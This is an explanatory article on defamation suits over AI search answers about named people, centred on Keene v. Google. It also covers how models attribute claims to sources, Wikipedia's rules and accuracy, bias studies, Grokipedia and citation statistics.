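# Chatbot answers about people and groups: encyclopedia sources, disputed claims and defamation

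## A false answer credited to Wikipedia, and the terms needed to discuss it

Chatbots and AI search tools answer questions about named people and organisations using what a language model learned in training and web pages that software fetches when the question comes in. Wikipedia, the volunteer-written encyclopedia, is a major source for both. Wrong answers sometimes repeat a source's error and sometimes credit a source with a statement that never appeared there. People and companies who believe that such answers damaged them have begun to sue, in the United States mostly for defamation, which covers false statements of fact that harm a reputation. Courts in the United States and Germany issued some of the first rulings on these suits in 2025 and 2026. One of the American cases, *Keene v. Google*, concerns a statement that included the words "according to Wikipedia".

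### Keene v. Google

James Keene is an author and television producer. In 1997 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year prison sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to become an FBI informant in prison and gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Prosecutors eventually secured Hall's conviction, and authorities expunged Keene's. Keene wrote a memoir about the episode, which Apple TV adapted as the miniseries *Black Bird*. This history comes from a ruling by Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois, which law professor Eugene Volokh quoted at length in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026).

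Keene's suit is about AI Overviews, the model-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. He alleges that in May and June 2025 at least four Overviews contained false statements about him. Three appeared for the search "Jimmy Keene net worth" and the fourth for "Is Jimmy Keene still alive". Each cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that, according to Keene, contained none of the false statements. He added more statements, dated 2026, in an amended complaint that Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes in detail.

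| Date alleged | Wording alleged | Position in the case |
|---|---|---|
| 24–30 May 2025 | "is serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia" | Allowed to proceed |
| 24–30 May 2025 | A life sentence for "the murders of three women" | Allowed to proceed |
| May–June 2025 | "was convicted of drug trafficking" | Not among those allowed to proceed |
| 27 June 2025 | A life sentence without parole "in Butner, North Carolina" | Allowed to proceed |
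| 15 June 2026 | The Butner statement again | Added October 2026 |
| 8 July 2026 | "successful drug/gun dealer" | Added October 2026 |
| 27 September 2026 | "former drug-dealing kingpin" | Added October 2026 |
| 28 September 2026 | Ten years in prison for "a marijuana and weapons conspiracy" | Added October 2026 |

Keene says he complained to Google on 27 May 2025, on 31 May, and again after 27 June. He says the company apologised each time and blamed the statements on an AI error. He sued in the Circuit Court of Cook County, Illinois, and the case moved to federal court that September. In November the two sides told the judge that any trial would take about a week, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025).

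Google asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing mainly that an AI Overview does not convey facts in the sense that defamation law requires. It said that a disclaimer warns users that AI answers "may include mistakes" and that the summaries are starting points for further reading. In a reply brief of 12 January 2026, which Mealey's summarised in *Google* (2026), it argued that ordinary users would not take the answers as fact, given the disclaimers. Google also argued that anyone could have checked the Overviews against the linked Wikipedia article or the other search results. This argument works only if the Wikipedia article was right, which is Keene's own position.

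Durkin ruled on 14 September 2026 and let the case go forward on three of the four original Overviews. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. Nobody has yet proved what the Overviews contained, what the Wikipedia page contained on the same days, or what Google knew.

Durkin noted that the disclaimer appeared in neither the complaint nor the exhibits, and that test searches by Keene's lawyer had produced no such warning. Whether users saw one was therefore a factual dispute for later, and he assumed for the time being that they had not. The ruling leaves open how much a disclaimer matters when everyone agrees that it was displayed. Durkin also found that Google's cases did not support the idea that linking to a correct source cures a false statement. Users would discover the contradiction only by reading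 the Wikipedia article, and many who had no reason to doubt the answer would not do so.

Google also relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that OpenAI won in 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, classes the answer as pure fabrication, meaning a statement that the model produces and no source supports. OpenAI won partly because the journalist could not reasonably have believed the answer. He had received fictional answers from ChatGPT before, had accepted terms that warned of incorrect output, and had seen several further warnings. Durkin thought an ordinary Google search was different, because someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" wants a fact, not a piece of AI writing. He quoted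 Google's own description of search as a way to "connect a user most efficiently to relevant and reliable information".

The Overview that is no longer in the case, "was convicted of drug trafficking", is also the closest to the record, since Keene did plead guilty to a drug conspiracy. According to the amended complaint, the court dismissed the original third exhibit on Google's motion. Bot Mutiny could not confirm what that exhibit was, but the numbering fits the drug-trafficking statement.

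Keene filed the amended complaint, which has a single count of defamation, on 14 October 2026. It relies heavily on Google's delay, which Keene presents as proof of fault. He argues that Google had still not taken reasonable steps to correct the misinformation seventeen months after his first complaint. Among the new material, the Butner statement best supports this argument, because Keene alleges that it reappeared almost a year after he reported it. The other additions are more uneven. Keene says that he never sold guns, never faced weapons charges and was never a "kingpin", but each statement he disputes combines the disputed claim with a drug conviction that he once had. The amount he demands is also unclear, because the first page of the complaint gives at least $2.5 million and a later paragraph asks for "$250.000.000", with full stops instead of commas. Google had not answered the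 amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it the day after it was filed.

### Recall, retrieval and the AI Overview

A language model can produce a statement about a person in two ways. The first is recall, in which the model writes from what it learned in training without looking anything up. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings to make the model better at predicting text, and in the process the model picks up many facts and the usual ways of phrasing them. It does not keep a library of documents to consult later, and it normally has no record of which document a fact came from. When a model working from recall adds "according to Wikipedia", it predicts those words in the same way as the rest of the text. The attribution may be correct, since encyclopedia articles are common in training data, but the model has not checked it.

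In retrieval, a search system finds web pages or passages that seem relevant to the user's question and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model then uses that text to write an answer, and the product usually displays links to the pages. The answer can be up to date, and it can cover people too obscure for the model to have learned much about. But the model is still predicting text and can still rely on recall, so it may fill gaps in the pages from what it learned in training, misread the text, or treat two people as one.

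An AI Overview combines a search engine with a model of this kind, in Google's case Gemini, as the security company Malwarebytes explains in *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026). It differs from a chatbot mainly in that people get it along with the search results they asked for, without having decided to ask an AI system as ChatGPT users do. The scale is different too. Malwarebytes cites a *New York Times* analysis that found Overviews accurate about nine times in ten, and puts Google's volume at more than five trillion searches a year. Multiplying those figures would not give a count of damaging errors, because not every search produces an Overview and few concern a named person, but even a small share of that total would be a lot of wrong answers.

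The life sentence looks like a case of conflation, where facts about one person or organisation are attached to another, usually because the two share a name or a context. This is a guess, based on two things. Keene and Hall were in the same prison and appear in the same memoir and television series, and a life sentence for murder fits Hall, the suspected serial killer, much better than Keene, the informant.

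### What a citation shows

A link beside a statement shows that the system associated the linked page with the answer, but it does not establish that the page contains the statement. In a retrieval product, the link usually means that the search step found the page. According to Keene, readers who clicked through would have found a Wikipedia article that did not mention a life sentence.

A linked page may also be about the wrong subject. In 2026, a Munich court heard a case brought by two publishing companies that AI Overviews had tied to scams and subscription traps. One of the cited sources was a real warning notice from a law firm, but it concerned another company, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). *Defamatory AI summaries*, from the legal publisher Chambers, reports that the court found the linked search results did not support the statements in the Overviews.

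If the cited page does contain the statement, the page may still be wrong. The answer then matches its source but is false, and someone has to correct the page as well as the answer.

Attribution in words goes further than a link by saying whose claim a statement is. "According to Wikipedia, Keene is serving a life sentence" contains two claims, one about Keene and one about Wikipedia. The second is unusually easy to test, because Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its articles and anyone can look up what the page on Keene contained on 24 May 2025. If his account is correct, the Overview was wrong about both Keene and Wikipedia, and a reader who later learned the truth might well blame Wikipedia's editors for something they never wrote.

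Google considered the link a safeguard because it let users check the answer. Durkin thought that putting a source beside a factual statement leads readers to believe the statement has already been checked, so they don't need to check it themselves. Both can be true of the same link, depending on how many people click it.

In most American suits over AI answers, as in Keene's, the plaintiff alleges that the damaging statement exists only in the AI answer. Volokh noted this pattern in Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, while discussing another case against Google. He observed that plaintiffs do not usually complain of "Garbage In, Garbage Out", where an AI system summarises inaccurate material from the web. The pattern may partly reflect which cases are attractive to bring, since a person whose problem begins with a false web page may act against that page first. It is therefore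 not good evidence that AI systems rarely copy bad sources faithfully.

### Four kinds of claim

"False statement" describes the claim about the life sentence well enough, but much of what people object to in AI answers is harder to classify. An invented charity director, Edda Marlowe, and her invented charity, Northfold Relief, can serve as an example.

Suppose a chatbot answers that Marlowe served two years in prison for fraud. She has never faced a criminal charge, and court records would confirm that. The chatbot's claim is a **plain falsehood**. No informed person disputes that it is false, so a careful answer has no competing views to balance and should leave the claim out. The claim about Keene's life sentence is also a plain falsehood, if the facts are as he alleges.

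**A disputed fact.** The chatbot's answer is that Marlowe knew the wiring in one of the charity's shelters was unsafe before a fire broke out there. Two former colleagues say they warned her. She says they did not, and no inquiry has settled it. Either she knew or she did not, but the available evidence does not show which, so an answer that presents either version as established goes beyond that evidence.

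**A reported allegation.** A former treasurer has accused Marlowe, in a lawsuit, of falsifying the accounts. A report that he made the accusation can be accurate even if the accusation is baseless. A summary that shortens "accused of falsifying" to "falsified" presents the accusation as fact. Two American lawsuits from 2026 make roughly this complaint. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the law blog that Volokh founded, the plaintiffs say that AI summaries of published documents overstated the allegations in them. One suit involves Sergii Grybniak, whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator of financial markets, had charged with fraud and with failing to register securities. A court had granted the agency summary judgment on the registration charges. The same post notes that newspapers face this sort of claim all the time. Volokh's count in Reason's *Large Libel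 Models* lists the two suits as the eighth and ninth AI libel suits in American courts.

An answer that calls Northfold Relief an extremist organisation applies a **label**. No single record could prove or disprove it, because whether the word applies depends on the criteria and on who applies them. People who agree on every fact about the charity may still disagree about the label. A chatbot can report that a named body uses the term, which can be checked, or apply the term without attribution. "Former drug-dealing kingpin" is partly a label, since Keene admitted to a drug conspiracy and the dispute is over how large a figure he was.

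A statement about a person or group is a contested claim if its truth, wording or fairness is seriously in dispute. Disputed facts, unproven allegations and labels all qualify. A plain falsehood does not, however often a chatbot repeats it. A claim's category can also change. A judgment against Marlowe would turn the treasurer's allegation into an established finding, and an answer based on last year's article would then be out of date because it would still treat the finding as an allegation.

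### The elements of defamation

American courts have so far decided these suits mostly under existing rules. In *Starbuck v. Google*, the conservative commentator Robby Starbuck sued over other AI output. The judge's opinion, on the Delaware Courts website, refers to "a new frontier for defamation law", but the judge relied on established case law to deny Google's motion to dismiss and did not examine the new questions in depth.

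Individual states set the rules for defamation, within limits that the US Supreme Court has derived from the constitutional protection of free speech. The claimant first has to show a false statement of fact about an identifiable person or organisation, of a kind that damages reputation. Small errors do not count if the substance is true. Saying that someone got ten years in prison when he got nine would rarely support a claim. Keene's objection to the "marijuana and weapons conspiracy" may therefore depend on how much worse the mention of weapons makes the accusation. Opinion is also protected unless it implies facts that a court could test, so courts find labels harder to judge than statements about prison sentences.

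In defamation law, publication means that the statement reached at least one person other than its subject, so an Overview that only Keene had seen would not be enough. He alleges that relatives, friends and acquaintances saw two of the original Overviews, and the amended complaint lists people who, he says, saw the same or similar results. It matters who those people were. Writing about Starbuck's suit in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Volokh distinguished readers whom the AI output might have deceived from people who already knew it was false and were investigating it. A lawyer who runs searches to collect screenshots belongs to the second group.

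The third element is fault, and the standard depends on who is suing. A private person usually has to show negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Public officials and public figures have to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, spite is not part of the test. The Supreme Court set this rule for officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964 and later extended it to public figures. It reasoned that debate about public matters needs some room for honest error and that prominent people can answer back more easily than others. Limited public figures fall between the two groups, because they count as public only in connection with a particular controversy or subject. According to Bot Mutiny, Keene is a limited public figure for the purposes of this case, so he has to prove actual malice.

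That standard assumes a mind, and it is unclear whether a language model has one, so Volokh looks instead at what people at the company knew. He thought Starbuck might meet the standard if Starbuck could prove his allegation that Google kept publishing the statements after its executives and lawyers knew they were false. Notice, meaning a complaint that tells the developer a specific statement is false, can help show that knowledge, which is why Keene's three complaints in 2025 are central to his case.

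The last element is harm. Ordinarily a claimant may have to prove a concrete loss, such as a cancelled contract, but some accusations are so damaging that courts presume the injury. Lawyers call this defamation per se. The traditional examples include a false accusation of a serious crime and a false claim that someone is unfit for their profession. Keene has pleaded only this form, and the statement about a life sentence for three murders clearly fits it. The presumption covers only harm, so he still has to prove that the statements were false and that Google was at fault.

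German courts decide similar disputes under a general right of personality, which they derive from the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and free development and weigh against the other side's freedom of expression. Companies have a comparable protection for their business reputation. German law has no actual malice rule, although prominent people must tolerate more criticism than others. A claimant who wants only to stop a statement does not need to prove fault, and a defendant who has asserted damaging facts will generally have to prove them. Claimants usually send a letter demanding that the defendant stop, then apply for an injunction, as the Munich publishers did. Moody (2026), in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, relays an account in which Google failed to respond properly to their letter and the court then issued a temporary injunction. The order required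 Google to remove the statements or pay a fine, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*.

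## Encyclopedias as the basis for answers about people: the case for and against

In his complaint, Keene assumes that Wikipedia was right about him and the AI Overview was wrong. Critics of Wikipedia would not assume it is right about anyone. They argue that it has its own errors and slants, which AI tools pass on to people who never open the article. Wikipedia's defenders reply that no other free source covers so many people under such strict rules. The rules on claims about living people are probably stricter than most readers realise, and much of the argument is about how reliably volunteers apply them.

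### How the rules handle a claim about a person

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, an editor may add a statement only if a reliable source has already published it, however certain the editor is that it is true. A reliable source is one with a reputation for fact-checking, so newspapers and academic books usually qualify, while personal blogs and forum posts usually do not. Whoever adds or restores a statement must supply a source that directly supports it. Quotations and any material that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge also need an inline citation, which is a reference placed at that point in the text.

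The neutral point of view policy deals with disagreement among those sources. Editors describe the significant published views in rough proportion to their prominence and say in the text who holds which view. They leave out views that only a tiny minority holds. Neutrality here means fidelity to published sources, so a harsh article about someone complies with the policy if reliable sources are harsh about that person on the whole.

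In its May 2024 version, Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy adds stricter requirements. Edda Marlowe, the invented charity director, can show how they work:

- **The prison sentence.** No source supports the claim that she served two years for fraud. Editors must delete it immediately, without discussing it first, and the usual limit on repeatedly undoing other people's edits does not apply.
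- **The shelter fire.** Newspapers have reported both her account and that of her former colleagues. The article should give both and say whose they are.
- **The treasurer's lawsuit.** An editor may not rely on the court filing itself, because the policy bars court records as support for claims about living people. If Marlowe is a public figure and several reliable outlets have covered the accusation, the article can report it as an accusation, along with her denial. If she is little known, editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion of a crime until a court convicts her.
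- **The label.** The article may call her an extremist only if reliable sources commonly do. Editors may not put her biography in a category for extremism at all, because a category name has no room for a qualification.

Charities and other groups get less protection than individuals. The verifiability policy tells editors not to leave badly sourced, damaging claims about groups in an article, but most of the detailed rules cover only individuals. Much of the protection also depends on a word or two, such as "alleged", which a chatbot can drop when it shortens a sentence.

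### The defenders' case

Britta Gustafson, who has followed Wikipedia since its first months and still edits it, argues in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) that disputes improve its articles. When someone challenges a statement, the rule on proportionate weight leads editors to look for more and better sources, and the text that survives is stronger. If they still disagree, they can take the dispute through a series of public forums. She admits that this takes a lot of skill and patience.

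The process is also unusually open. Wikipedia shows the old versions of each article, when each change was made and by which account or IP address, and editors argue about the wording on a public discussion page. A person who objects to a sentence can usually find out when it appeared and what source the editor gave. Few newspapers offer such a record, and a chatbot working from recall cannot. Prominent articles have many regular readers and editors, so a crude falsehood is unlikely to last long. An ordinary editor can remove it without waiting for a company to answer a complaint.

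Some older evidence supports Wikipedia's accuracy. In December 2005 the journal *Nature* had experts compare 42 science articles in Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found four serious errors in each, and 162 smaller errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia against 123 in *Britannica*. That was a good result for a volunteer project not yet five years old. But the comparison covered science, where people rarely have a personal stake in the wording, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of biographies.

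The defenders' most practical argument is that the alternatives to Wikipedia are often worse. *Britannica* covers far fewer people, and many newspaper archives charge for access. For a moderately well-known person, an AI tool that avoided Wikipedia would often have to rely on the person's own website, social media, gossip sites or whatever a critic had published. Almost none of these have to cite a source or include a denial.

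Even so, Wikipedia does not present its articles as authoritative. Because volunteers write them, the verifiability policy forbids editors to cite one Wikipedia article as a source for another. Editors must find the sources behind the article, check them, and cite them directly. An AI tool that answers from the article and links to it skips this check.

### Hoaxes and pages few people watch

On 26 May 2005 an unregistered user created a Wikipedia article about John Seigenthaler, a journalist who had once worked for Robert Kennedy. It falsely said that people had briefly thought Seigenthaler was directly involved in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. Three days later a volunteer corrected a spelling mistake but left the accusation in place. The accusation stayed up for about four months, until a friend told Seigenthaler about it. Answers.com and Reference.com, which republished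 Wikipedia's text, showed the old version for weeks longer. The author turned out to be a manager at a delivery company who had meant it as a joke and did not know that people used Wikipedia seriously.

That December, Wikipedia stopped unregistered users from creating articles on its English site, and on the 17th its editors introduced the policy on living persons. In January 2009, after vandals falsely reported the deaths of two US senators, co-founder Jimmy Wales supported a further proposal to hold changes to articles about living people until an experienced editor had approved them. The English edition eventually applied that kind of review only to selected pages.

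The present rules would require the first editor who noticed the Seigenthaler accusation to delete it, but they work only if someone notices. Gustafson defends the rules but says that second-tier articles do not consistently get much attention from editors. She has recently corrected bias and disinformation in articles on Balkan politicians, wealthy businessmen outside the United States and people accused of sexual harassment. Many of the articles she fixes play down negative information about their subjects or present a controversy flatteringly. Critics of Wikipedia tend to focus on smears, but an AI answer based on a flattering article is also misleading, and its subject has no reason to complain.

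An article that few people have checked is a bigger problem when a chatbot draws on it. Someone who opens the article can see that it is short, has few references or carries a warning banner. In a chatbot's answer, the same material reads just like material from an article that hundreds of people have checked.

Circular sourcing can leave a false claim in an article even when editors follow the rules. Suppose someone adds to Marlowe's article the false claim that she once managed a casino. A reporter copies it into a newspaper profile, and another editor then cites the profile in the article as a reliable source. Under Wikipedia's policies, editors should not cite publications that rely on Wikipedia, but a newspaper profile seldom says where each detail came from. A chatbot that retrieved both pages would appear to have two independent sources for the claim.

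### The charge of political slant

The argument about slant is partly about which news outlets Wikipedia's editors trust. The editors keep a list of ratings, and a low rating makes it hard to use an outlet in an article about a living person. According to AllSides, a company that rates the political leanings of news outlets, Wikipedia classes 84% of the outlets that AllSides places on the left as "generally reliable", but a smaller share of those on the right. The gap could come from editors' political prejudice or from differences in how well the outlets check facts. Separating the two would require a measure of accuracy that both sides accept.

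The other part concerns how articles describe people. *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024) examined 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and institutions. Rozado took the terms from existing lists so that he could not pick convenient examples. He found the English Wikipedia paragraphs that mentioned them and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rate a random sample as treating the term negatively, neutrally or positively. He then converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to +1 and averaged them.

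Rozado found a mild to moderate tendency in Wikipedia to mention right-of-centre figures more negatively. The tendency appeared for US presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices, journalists and news organisations, and for the leaders of Western countries, but not for American think tanks, and it was negligible for British MPs. He found that Wikipedia's political associations partly matched those in an OpenAI language component, but acknowledged that something else, such as shared source material, could have shaped both.

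The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published the report. The most detailed response, Bayer (2024), appeared in the Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia volunteers write, so both sides have a stake in the dispute. Bayer's review, also titled *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, credited Rozado with choosing names carefully and publishing his data, but objected that he had apparently not compared the model's ratings with those of human experts. Rozado had only checked that words such as "prosperity" scored well and "disease" scored badly. The data give some grounds for concern about individual ratings. For example, the model rated one paragraph as positive about a think tank, though the paragraph only lists a man's career, including five years as the think tank's director.

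Bayer's more basic objection is that fair coverage would not necessarily give the left and right equal scores. Wikipedia's policy is to reflect reliable sources, which may themselves be more negative about one side, with or without good reason. Most of Rozado's groups are also American, while Wikipedia's editors and readers are international. The results for individual leaders don't follow party lines very closely. Tony Abbott and Scott Morrison are both former Australian prime ministers from the same centre-right party, but among Western leaders Abbott had the most negative score and Morrison was roughly level with a Spanish socialist for the most positive.

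Rozado's figures therefore support the claim that Wikipedia's mentions of prominent American conservatives are, on average, somewhat more negative in tone. They do not measure whether the negative passages are unfair, because an accurate sentence about a senator's conviction would lower the average just as an unfair remark would.

Earlier research measured bias by vocabulary instead of sentiment. Greenstein and Zhu counted phrases that each US party favours, such as "estate tax" for Democrats and "death tax" for Republicans, and found a Democratic lean in Wikipedia's political articles. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* reports that the roughly 70,000 articles on US politics became more neutral on average over time, mostly because new articles balanced the old ones. Revisions to existing articles contributed only slightly. This counts somewhat against Gustafson's view that argument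 between editors corrects bias, at least for the years studied.

AllSides says that seven studies and analyses show a left-wing bias. They are not all independent, since two are by Rozado, and AllSides says that one of those used AllSides' own media ratings.

The best-known critic is Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Wales and has long accused it of abandoning neutrality. In 2026 he tried to start "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity", a group of editors who would work to change how articles represent viewpoints, religions, parties and nationalities. On 22 June, Wikipedia banned him indefinitely. Editors cited canvassing, which means recruiting sympathetic outsiders to influence a decision, and said he was not there to help build an encyclopedia.

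Sanger denies the canvassing. *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’* (Bandler, 2026) reports that he called the process a "kangaroo court" and said he was banned for trying to protect disfavoured views, including Jewish and pro-Israel ones. He repeated the charge of censorship in an essay for the Free Press, *I Co-Founded Wikipedia. Now I’m Banned for Life* (2026). Gustafson says that proposing the project broke no rule, and that the rule against canvassing stops outsiders from rigging open discussions. The dispute is about how Wikipedia governs itself. Whether Sanger canvassed and whether the ban was fair do not settle whether the articles are slanted.

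The House Oversight Committee has also opened an investigation into alleged bias and manipulation on Wikipedia, according to Talk 1200's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026). The investigation gives the allegations political weight but adds no evidence about the articles until the committee publishes findings.

### Grokipedia

Elon Musk shares Sanger's view of Wikipedia, and in October 2025 his company xAI launched Grokipedia as an alternative. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) explains that Grok, xAI's family of language models, writes and revises the articles and chooses the citations. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot make them. Early versions included articles that xAI had copied or adapted from Wikipedia under its free licence.

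Grokipedia's text is often close to Wikipedia's. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia articles carrying the Wikipedia licence were on average 90% similar to their Wikipedia counterparts, and the others 77%. Grokipedia's articles were much longer and cited twice as many sources, but a smaller share of those sources were reliable. They included 42 citations of the neo-Nazi site Stormfront and 34 of the conspiracy site InfoWars, while Wikipedia had none of either. The reliability comparison relied partly on Wikipedia editors' ratings, which critics such as Sanger consider biased, but the Stormfront count did not.

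Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* reports the opposite result on the number of sources. Researchers compared about 18,000 pairs of articles, starting from Wikipedia's most-edited pages. Grok had extensively rewritten 66% of them, and those were longer, more complex and relied on fewer references. The two studies used different selections of articles and may also have used different ways of counting references, since a much longer article can have more references in total but fewer per paragraph.

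The political differences between Wikipedia and Grokipedia are smaller than the publicity suggests. The Dublin team found that both mostly drew on left-leaning news sources, and that Grokipedia moved to the right on religion, history, literature and art. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which both mostly framed subjects in left-leaning ways, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. It also notes that all previous research used version 0.1 of Grokipedia, which was much wordier than version 0.2, so the measurements may already be out of date.

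Other companies' chatbots have begun to use Grokipedia. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited it nine times in answers to just over a dozen test questions, some of them about the British historian Richard Evans. The test was too small to show how often this happens. It creates another loop, in which one company's chatbot relies on an article that another company's model wrote, perhaps from Wikipedia. If Grokipedia and Wikipedia agree about a person, it may be only because one copied the other.

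### How often AI tools cite Wikipedia

Wikipedia is at or near the top of most published rankings of the websites that AI tools cite, but its measured share varies greatly. Four of the measurements come from companies that sell tools for tracking visibility in search and AI answers, and so have an interest in making citations seem important. These are Stox's *The 10 Most Mentioned Domains for ChatGPT, Perplexity, and AI Overviews* (which uses data from the company Ahrefs), Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025), Similarweb's *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs* and an analysis by Goodie. Two research papers, *Answer Bubbles* (2026) and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), report their own counts. In the table, Perplexity is an AI search engine, and AI Mode is Google's chatbot-style search.

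| Measured by | Period | Unit | Wikipedia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stox | June 2025 | Share of mentions | ChatGPT 16.3%, Perplexity 12.5%, AI Overviews 8.4% |
| Semrush | July–October 2025 | Answers citing it | ChatGPT about 55%, later under 20%; AI Mode 2–3%; Perplexity 0.8% |
| Similarweb | January–February 2026, US | Share of citations | ChatGPT 13.15%, AI Mode 5.21% |
| Goodie | October 2025–March 2026 | Share of citations | 3.4% across several systems |
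| *Answer Bubbles* | Published March 2026 | Queries citing it | Search GPT 49%, AI Overviews 28% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Published May 2026 | Share of citations | 3.6% across several systems |

Much of the variation arises because some figures measure Wikipedia's share of citations and others the share of answers that cite it. If every answer had ten links, one of them to Wikipedia, Wikipedia would account for 10% of citations but appear in 100% of answers. This does not explain the figures for Perplexity, where Semrush's 0.8% of answers is far lower than Stox's 12.5% of mentions, when it should be higher. The two companies presumably asked very different questions. *Answer Bubbles* shows how much the subject matters, since Search GPT cited Wikipedia for 35% of business queries and 74% of music queries.

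The figures can also change quickly. Semrush, which tracked about 230,000 prompts weekly, found that Wikipedia's presence in ChatGPT answers collapsed around mid-September 2025, and Reddit's fell at about the same time. Many marketers blamed a technical change in Google's search results. Semrush's specialist thought it more likely that ChatGPT was trying not to rely too much on a few sites, but had no direct evidence. Similarweb's total also needs some caution, because it describes its dataset as nearly 600,000 citations, but its ChatGPT percentages alone imply about 900,000.

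Pew Research Center analyzed the actual browsing of American adults in March 2025, including more than 68,000 searches by over 900 people, according to Search Engine Journal. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the sources in Google's AI summaries and 17% of those in ordinary results, though Wikipedia links were somewhat more common in the summaries. *Answer Bubbles* instead found Wikipedia in ordinary Google results for 81% of its queries and in AI Overviews for only 28%, so it is unclear whether Google's move to AI summaries has made Wikipedia more prominent.

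Counting links may understate Wikipedia's influence on the answers. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises an audit by Huang and colleagues of five systems on 11,000 real queries. Wikipedia was the most-cited site and was also over-represented in the text of the generated summaries. Links also do not capture what models learned from Wikipedia in training. None of these counts separates questions about named people from questions about other topics, so how often an AI answer about a person relies on Wikipedia remains unmeasured.

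Some AI companies pay for access to Wikipedia through Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial service launched in 2021 by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the encyclopedia. Google became a customer the following year, and in January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its partners. The articles are free for anyone to reuse, so customers are paying for fast, dependable delivery in a convenient format. A live feed could carry a correction to an AI company within minutes, if the company's product uses it that way. But it would deliver a new hoax just as quickly, and the foundation does not guarantee that the articles are accurate. The arrangement also gives the foundation a financial interest in AI companies' continued use of Wikipedia.

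### Errors in the encyclopedia itself

The best recent measurement of Wikipedia's factual errors comes from Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They looked for contradictions because when two articles disagree about a fact, at least one is usually wrong. They broke articles from a November 2024 copy of English Wikipedia into single statements and drew 700 at random. Their system, CLAIRE, searched the rest of the encyclopedia for passages that conflicted with each statement, and a language model judged whether the conflict was real. It flagged 44 statements, of which human reviewers confirmed 23.

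That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. Across the whole encyclopedia, that interval would mean between 37.6 million and 121.9 million contradicted statements. The true rate could be higher, because CLAIRE can miss conflicts. History articles had the highest rate of contradictions, and mathematics articles had a much lower one. But the published rates by subject run from 5.6% to 17.7%, all above the overall rate, so they must use a different count and only their order is informative.

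Most of the contradictions are less serious than their total number suggests. In a separate collection of confirmed cases from Wikipedia's high-priority articles, 54.7% were conflicts over numbers, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date. In a typical example, a French nobleman born in 1492 became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title to 1492. Some of the other errors matter more for living people, particularly conflations, in which Wikipedia's editors, rather than a chatbot, had confused two people or things with similar names.

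CLAIRE detects contradictions, which are not the same as damaging falsehoods. It could have caught the Seigenthaler hoax only if another Wikipedia page had contradicted it, and it would not flag an unfair label that every article repeated. Rozado's study measures sentiment, so it would count both the hoax and a true accusation as negative. No study has measured how often Wikipedia articles contain false and damaging statements about living people, so their error rate cannot be compared with that of the chatbots.

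## Who should answer for a false statement: the developer, the source or the reader

When an AI answer falsely calls someone a criminal, three parties may share the blame: the company that built the system, whoever wrote the pages it drew on, and the reader who believed the answer without checking. If a source page contains the falsehood, its author is the obvious person to confront. But plaintiffs in most of the American suits say no source page contained it, so the argument has mainly been about the developer and the reader. Some writers would hold developers responsible much as the law holds newspapers responsible. Developers describe their answers as research aids that readers should check. Eugene Volokh has proposed a duty that arises mainly once a developer learns of a specific falsehood.

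### The case for treating developers as publishers

In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Akhil Bhardwaj argues that a company should answer for an AI summary because its own system produced the text, whereas search results point to what other people have written. Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, thinks a company takes on duties of care when it gives users a single, authoritative-sounding answer. Without such duties, readers alone have to tell truth from falsehood. He also accuses AI companies of inconsistency, because they claim constitutional protection for speech in some cases and call their systems mere tools in others.

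Tech Policy Press' *AI companies should be liable for the illegal conduct of AI chatbots* proposes that a provider should be liable whenever a human who gave the same advice would be, and should have the same free-speech defences. If a charity regulator's receptionist told callers that Edda Marlowe had been to prison, the legal question would be a familiar one. When the speaker is a chatbot, someone still has to decide whose knowledge and care count.

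There is also an economic argument for holding the developer responsible. The developer profits from the system, can test and change it, and can spread the cost of doing so over millions of users. Marlowe can do none of this, and she may not know what people are asking about her. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome the idea of making Google answer for its summaries.

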